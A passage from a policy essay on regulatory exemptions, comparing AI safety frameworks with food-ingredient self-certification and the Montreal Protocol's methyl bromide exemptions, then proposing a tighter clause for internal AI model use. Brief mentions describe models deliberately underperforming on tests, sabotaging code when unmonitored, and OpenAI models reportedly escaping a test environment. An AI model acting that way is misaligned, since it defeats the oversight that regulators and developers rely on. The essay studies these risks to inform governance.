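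The best overall score was 34%, but a company that adopted the strongest existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The gap was largest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined best practices reached 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Some companies had also weakened commitments without explaining why. Stelling and colleagues warn that if a company publishes no record of its changes, outsiders can't easily tell a weakened commitment from legitimate adaptation.

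The scores rely on subjective judgments and depend more on whether a commitment exists than on how good it is. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that the team based its criteria on.

Coggins and colleagues examined one policy in more depth in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They used affordance theory, which studies what an object or document makes people more or less able to do, to sort the framework's provisions into those that request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow an action. They then compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT.

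They found that the framework calls for OpenAI to evaluate only a small minority of the risks in the catalog, encourages it to deploy models with "Medium" capability for severe harm, and allows its chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. The last finding is the most relevant to exceptions, because it means that the chief executive can override a strict requirement.

The title's claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence. A framework for catastrophic risks doesn't need to cover every problem in a general catalog, and OpenAI has other policies on matters such as privacy. OpenAI's board can also reverse its executives' decisions. The study analyzed what the text permits, not what OpenAI did, and the company has adopted many of the safeguards the framework describes. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute five months later involved the kind of discretion Coggins and colleagues had identified.

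### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

American food law has let companies judge their own products on a much larger scale. In 1958 Congress required the FDA to approve new food additives before companies could sell them. It exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS), so companies did not have to prove the safety of familiar ingredients such as salt and vinegar.

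Companies can also apply the exception to new ingredients without telling the FDA. Since 1997 the agency has invited them to send a notice explaining their reasoning. If the FDA raises doubts, the company can withdraw the notice, which doesn't in itself stop it from selling the ingredient.

Neltner and colleagues (2013) examined who had made the safety judgments in all 451 notices that companies submitted between 1997 and 2012.

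| Who judged the ingredient safe | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer | 13.3% |
| An expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or a consulting firm | 64.3% |
| A standing expert panel chosen by a third party | 0% |

The same experts also served repeatedly. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts. A manufacturer could choose experts whose views it already knew, and an expert who often objected might receive fewer invitations. But few people may have the right training, so the repeat appointments don't show that the experts reached wrong conclusions.

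These figures cover only the companies that chose to notify the FDA. In 2011 researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that companies had declared about 1,000 other substances safe without telling the agency. The FDA can still act against an unsafe ingredient but may first learn of the ingredient from people who have become ill. If legislators had dropped the registration requirement for Article 6(3), European regulators would have faced a similar problem with AI systems.

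In 2022 the FDA received almost 400 reports of illness, including 133 hospitalizations, from people who had eaten a frozen lentil dish sold by Daily Harvest. The company identified tara flour, a little-used ingredient made from the seeds of a South American tree, as the likely cause. The FDA had never evaluated the flour for use in food. In 2024 it concluded that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe.

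## How exceptions can be kept narrow

Drafters have at least eight ways to keep an exception from becoming as loose as the one for food ingredients. Each has drawbacks and can fail.

### Eight limits and their weak points

A purpose test limits an exception to a stated aim and what that aim requires. The International Court of Justice applied this kind of test when it compared Japan's whale catch with its research questions. Whoever uses the exception has to write a plan, and someone else has to read it. The test is useless if the stated purpose is as broad as "research".

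Whoever decides whether an exception applies should not benefit from the decision. US guidance on human-subjects research recommends that researchers not decide for themselves that a study is exempt from ethical review. But outside review takes time, and it may not be independent if the applicant chooses and pays the reviewer. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office sent an invented study of a surgical gel to three commercial review boards. Two rejected it, but one approved it, and a real company would have needed only one approval.

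Advance notice commits users of an exception to an account of what they are doing before they know the outcome. If the notices go into a public register, outsiders can also count its users. Such a system costs little to run, but it needs enforcement. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public website, generally within a year. That public register made it possible for DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) to calculate that sponsors had met the deadline for only 41% of trials. They also found that the government had not fined anyone.

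Some duties can continue during an exemption, such as keeping records, protecting a model from theft and reporting accidents. Drafters may be tempted to keep the duties that are easiest to perform, such as filing an annual form, even though these take up staff time and may not reduce the risk.

A cap limits the total amount of exempt activity, and drafters can lower it every year. The regulator then doesn't have to judge each request perfectly, because a mistake in one user's favor leaves less for the others. But a cap requires something to count, and tonnes of a gas work well for this. A cap on exempt AI use could count models, staff or computing power, but it would still allow one researcher to do something dangerous with one model.

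A sunset clause works only if someone decides at each renewal whether the exemption is still needed. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981 as a temporary measure, extended it 16 times and made it permanent in 2015. A stricter clause would require new evidence for every renewal, but this would add paperwork and make it harder for those who rely on the exemption to plan.

Charging for an exception makes users consider whether they need it, but it can also make them feel entitled to it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centers in Israel, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. A fee also restrains the richest companies least, and these tend to have the most capable AI models.

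Finally, a rule against splitting or relabelling counts related activities together, whatever the user calls them. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Such rules can also catch people who meant no harm. A Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money for this offense and found in 2017 that 91% involved money from legal sources.

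### How methyl bromide was phased out

The best-documented success, the exemptions for methyl bromide, combined most of these limits. Methyl bromide is a gas that kills pests in soil, stored food and buildings, but it also destroys ozone. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by the start of 2005, and developing countries by the start of 2015. Governments could ask for "critical-use" exemptions.

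The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which governments agreed in 1997, treats a use of a chemical as critical only if losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. Even then, the country must take every feasible step to reduce the use and its emissions, and must use up existing stocks first. It must also show that work is under way on alternatives that would make the exemption unnecessary.

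Each exemption goes through five steps:

1. Users apply to their own government. In the United States they had to send technical and economic evidence every year, even if they had applied before, according to a notice from the EPA (2006).
2. The government reviews the applications and nominates uses, with a tonnage for each.
3. An international committee of specialists compares each nomination with the criteria. It can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or ask for more information.
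4. The treaty's member governments decide together at their annual meeting.
5. The country authorizes the use, then reports how much methyl bromide it used and how much it has left.

The committee had 18 members from 15 countries in 2024, and members must keep their disclosures of interest up to date. The committee publishes its assumptions, such as how much gas a field needs, and can't change them without the governments' approval. The table shows selected years from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), with the final decision for 2025.

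| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,700 | About 16,050 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 |
| 2010 | 4,044 | 3,572 |
| 2012 | 1,460 | 1,261 |
| 2015 | 917 | 745 |
| 2020 | 111 | 83 |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005 and one for 2025. Requests rose in 2015, when the ban began to apply to developing countries, and then fell again. The last nomination came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Canada's approved amount stayed at about five tonnes a year from 2011 to 2022, so annual review was slow to reduce use by a persistent applicant. The amount then fell every year, and Canada has committed not to request any in 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*.

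The review was not especially strict at first. By 2008 the United States had received about 90% of what it requested, according to the EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Down To Earth (2004), an Indian environmental magazine, reported that before the ban began, governments had already approved over 11,700 tonnes for 2006, plus 3,000 tonnes provisionally. Growers told American officials that they might have to use costlier and less effective treatments, while environmental groups and some governments wanted to end the use of methyl bromide quickly, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The compromise allowed more damage to the ozone layer in the early years. But a grower who got an exemption one year had to show again the next year that no alternative would do, and that became harder as alternatives improved.

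The figures also overstate how completely farmers stopped using methyl bromide. Only countries that apply for exemptions have to report their stocks, so a country that stops applying can use up old supplies unobserved. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel thinks developing countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks. The treaty also has an uncapped exemption for fumigating traded goods against pests, and countries still use roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for that.

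The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency just by notifying the secretariat. Experts then review the use against the ordinary criteria. The limit was tiny compared with the exemptions for 2005, but it is now seven times Canada's last exemption. A fixed emergency allowance can become the largest remaining exception if nobody lowers it as the others shrink.

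The procedure was also slow, with each American round taking up to three years from application to final rule, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*. Farmers can plan crops that far ahead, but an AI model would be obsolete before its exemption was decided.

### The exemption for chemical feedstock

The same treaty has a much looser exemption for feedstock, chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, such as refrigerants and plastics. The treaty's definition of production excludes feedstock. Countries report the quantities, but they don't have to nominate uses or look for alternatives, and the exemption has no cap or end date.

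The reasoning was partly right, since a chemical that a factory turns into something else can't reach the ozone layer. But some of the chemical leaks. Feedstock use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose by roughly three-quarters between 2009 and 2019, according to the treaty's 2022 scientific assessment, and now exceeds a million tonnes a year. A 1% leak from a million tonnes would release 10,000 tonnes.

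Western and colleagues (2023) measured five banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air at sites around the world and found that emissions of all five had risen between 2010 and 2020. They linked the emissions of three mainly to factories that make substitutes for older CFCs, where the banned chemicals can escape as raw materials or by-products. They could not identify the source of the other two. The effect on the ozone layer was small, but a year's emissions of the five gases warmed the climate about as much as 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would.

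Governments have since asked for a closer look at feedstock, which the expert panel's *2024 TEAP Progress Report* (2024) covers. They knew to ask partly because scientists can detect leaks by sampling the air, even if no factory reports them. Internal use of an AI model leaves no comparable trace, so an AI exemption based on an untested assumption could fail for longer before anyone noticed.

### Proposals for AI

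Most proposals for AI try to make exempt activity easier to see. Kwon and Casper set out several options for internal models without endorsing any. A law could apply according to what a model does, such as performing work that the company relies on or reaching sensitive infrastructure. This targets the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. The law could instead apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. This threshold is easier to verify and harder to manipulate, but it would treat a model that summarizes millions of emails as more important than one that redesigns a single training run.

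They also suggest more detailed confidential reports that include the underlying test data and methods, and change records that an auditor could inspect. A model could be reassessed when it shows a dangerous ability or takes on a new kind of task, though a company might then train it to do badly on the tests. To enforce these measures, regulators could fine companies in proportion to revenue, hold executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting internal models, or block public releases until a company's internal use complied.

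Blocking releases is attractive because a regulator can do it without entering the developer's premises, but it has the same gap as the federal bill's ban on deployment. Every penalty depends on somebody discovering the violation, so Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential.

Yew and colleagues want lawmakers and enforcers to search rules for opportunities for avoision before companies find them. This takes a few people a few days, probably less work than any other proposal here. However, the search doesn't show which loopholes companies will use, and a drafter who closes all of them may produce a law that nobody can follow.

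Carnegie's November 2026 advice on implementing SB 53 is more about the people who will check companies' claims. Ziosi and her co-authors argue that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They treat the level of detail in safety frameworks as an early choice that will shape the system for years. This advice wouldn't remove any of SB 53's exceptions, but the confidential summaries of internal risk will achieve little unless someone in the state government can judge their quality.

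AI companies still disagree about who should be able to block a deployment. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator can't block one under the regime OpenAI proposed in mid-2026, while Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse one.

### A waiting period before internal use

A more specific rule would make companies test each new model for a fixed time before their own staff can use it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, by the LessWrong writer annawang (2026), gives the most detailed version. A developer would file with an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. For a set period, perhaps 10 days at first and eventually 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing.

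Changing the weights changes the hash, so a company couldn't test one version and deploy another. It could keep training the model during the wait. A company that filed a new version every day would always be using one at least 10 days old, but it would not fall further behind.

The proposal includes an emergency clause. If a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained another that could counter it, the auditor can release one named version for that incident only. A standards body or legislature then confirms or revokes the decision. The clause is much narrower than a general emergency power because the permission ends with the incident and doesn't cover the next version.

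*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also recommends a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, but only for using a model to improve future models. A company could still use a new model to fix its payroll software on the first day. This rule is less restrictive, but the company has to decide which coding counts as AI research, and it has a reason to count as little as possible. The annawang version is easier to check because the only question is whether staff used the model for anything besides safety tests.

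Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and wants the company to stop. Fourteen days is also short for testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, apparently the longest documented window among recent models, and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation.

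In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calculated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, at 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The effect is limited because staff keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. These estimates come from one speculative model, but they suggest that a waiting period is better at making time for tests than at slowing the whole field.

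### Redrafting a loose exemption

Suppose a law bars developers from using a new frontier model internally until they have assessed its risks and an auditor has checked the assessment, which takes about four weeks. The law has this exemption: "These duties do not apply to models used internally for research, testing or related purposes, provided that the developer maintains appropriate safeguards."

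The table applies the five questions for judging an exception to this invented clause and to a stricter redraft.

| Question | Loose version | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The developer | An auditor whom the regulator assigns, within five working days |
| What must the developer show? | A "related purpose" | A written plan with a specific safety question, and reasons why the work needs this model, this many staff and this much access |
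| Who finds out? | Nobody | The auditor receives the plan and the model's hash before use begins; a public register gives the company's name, the dates and the general purpose |
| What duties remain? | "Appropriate safeguards" | Monitoring, full logs, protection of the weights, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| When does it end? | Never | After 60 days, or as soon as anyone uses the model for other work; one renewal, on new evidence |

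The redraft needs four more clauses. No company may have more than 100 people working with exempt models at once, and the limit falls to 50 after two years. Related projects count as one, whatever the company calls them. Each applicant pays into a common fund for auditors, so that no auditor depends on a particular client. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named model version for one incident. The regulator must confirm or revoke that release within three days.

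A team of twelve safety researchers might want a version of the new model without its usual refusals, to test whether it sabotages code when there is no sign of monitoring. They could start the same day under the loose clause, but under the redraft they would have to write a plan and might wait a week. That week may gain nothing if the researchers are careful. But if the model gets out of the test environment, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, the company will have logs of what happened and a duty to report it. Researchers also change their plans when they find something unexpected, so the auditor should be able to approve small amendments the same day.

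Now suppose the company gives the model to all 3,000 of its engineers as a coding agent and calls this a large-scale test because it collects their feedback. The loose clause would cover this rollout, but the redraft wouldn't, because no safety question requires 3,000 engineers to do their ordinary work with an unassessed model. Under the redraft, the company would have to finish the assessment first, and its engineers would use the previous model for another four weeks. Splitting the rollout into thirty "pilots" of 100 people wouldn't help, because the law would count them together.

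The hardest case is an urgent security fix. Attackers might be exploiting a flaw in the company's servers on a Saturday night, when a model that finished training on Thursday could repair it faster than the old one. Under the loose clause, the company could use the new model immediately and still be using it for everything else on Monday. Under the redraft, the auditor would allow that version to be used only to fix that flaw, and the permission would end when the repair was complete. This works only if an auditor is available that night. Legislators could instead let the company start at once and request permission within 24 hours, as European police can with facial recognition, but then an unassessed model might have access to live servers before anyone outside the company knew. Either way, the regulator's decision would probably come after the repair, so revoking permission would mainly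 affect the company's next request.

Attacking the redraft in the style of Yew and colleagues reveals at least one gap. A company could avoid the whole law by calling its model a minor update rather than a new model. The annawang proposal would partly close this gap by covering a family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and by penalizing a developer that wrongly claims otherwise. People would still argue about what counts as "substantially" more capable.

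### Objections to tighter exceptions

*What Should Be Done*, an essay on AI policy, points out that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay reduces that income. A minimum wait before internal use need not delay the release by the same amount, because the company can run its release tests during the wait. *Beware delaying public deployment*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that delaying only the public release could increase the danger, because the company can keep developing and using the model in the meantime. A minimum wait also gives staff less reason to rush their tests, since they gain nothing by finishing early.

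Companies also worry about leaks, and Kwon and Casper accept that a regulator's files could reach competitors through transparency laws or a security breach. The redraft reduces this risk by dividing the information. The hash reveals nothing useful about how a model works, the public register contains only general facts, and the detailed plan goes to one auditor. But an auditor who held several companies' plans would be a target for spies. Banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already share sensitive information with regulators under confidentiality rules, though this requires secure facilities and trained staff. Evaluators who work inside the company, as some now do at Anthropic, can read much of the material without taking copies.

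The shortage of expertise is harder to fix. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of the institutions OpenAI's proposal depends on don't exist yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which recommends audits of whole companies, including their internal use of models, calls for rapid growth in the number of auditors and for credible oversight of them. Governments must compete with AI companies for people with this expertise. Of the experts who worked on Carnegie's report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

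Some checks need little expertise. An official can confirm that a hash matches, that 60 days have passed or that 100 people have access without understanding how the model works. A regulator with few specialists could start with limits like these and save the specialists for reading plans.

The last objection is that a company will abandon a voluntary commitment that is too strict, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause. Gallagher describes a pattern in which companies drop safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Legislators can also postpone or weaken a law under pressure, as they did in Europe and Colorado. The methyl bromide exemptions suggest starting with generous approvals and a demanding procedure, since the treaty's governments gave users most of what they asked for in 2005 and almost nothing twenty years later. No one can know whether a stricter start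 would have driven large users such as the United States to defy the ban. For voluntary commitments, the equivalent is to start with a limit that a company can keep, then tighten it. Anthropic's 14-day wait could be such a start, but Amodei says only that the company hopes to formalize its voluntary steps over time.
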